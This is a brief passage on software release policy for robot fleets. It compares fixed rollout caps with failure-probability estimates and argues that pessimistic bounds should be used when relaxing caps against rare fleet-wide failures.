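A fixed cap, such as a maximum of 500 robots on a new release, is easy to understand and enforce, and it works even when the probability of a fault is unknown. But it treats every release alike. If a release repairs a defect that causes one failure per 10,000 robot-hours, holding back 3,500 robots in a fleet of 4,000 for 72 hours of operation would allow about 25 more failures. A cap on releases also doesn't limit how many robots a power cut affects.

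Estimates are clearly worth having for small and medium-sized failures, where an operator can check them against its records. For a total stop that has never happened, a cap and a stress test are a better basis for decisions, and any estimate should be given as a range. An operator that wants to use an estimate to relax the cap should have to show that the decision would still make sense at the pessimistic end of the range. After 50 releases without a fleet-wide failure, that means assuming a 6% chance that the next release will cause one, unless good evidence from elsewhere supports a lower figure.
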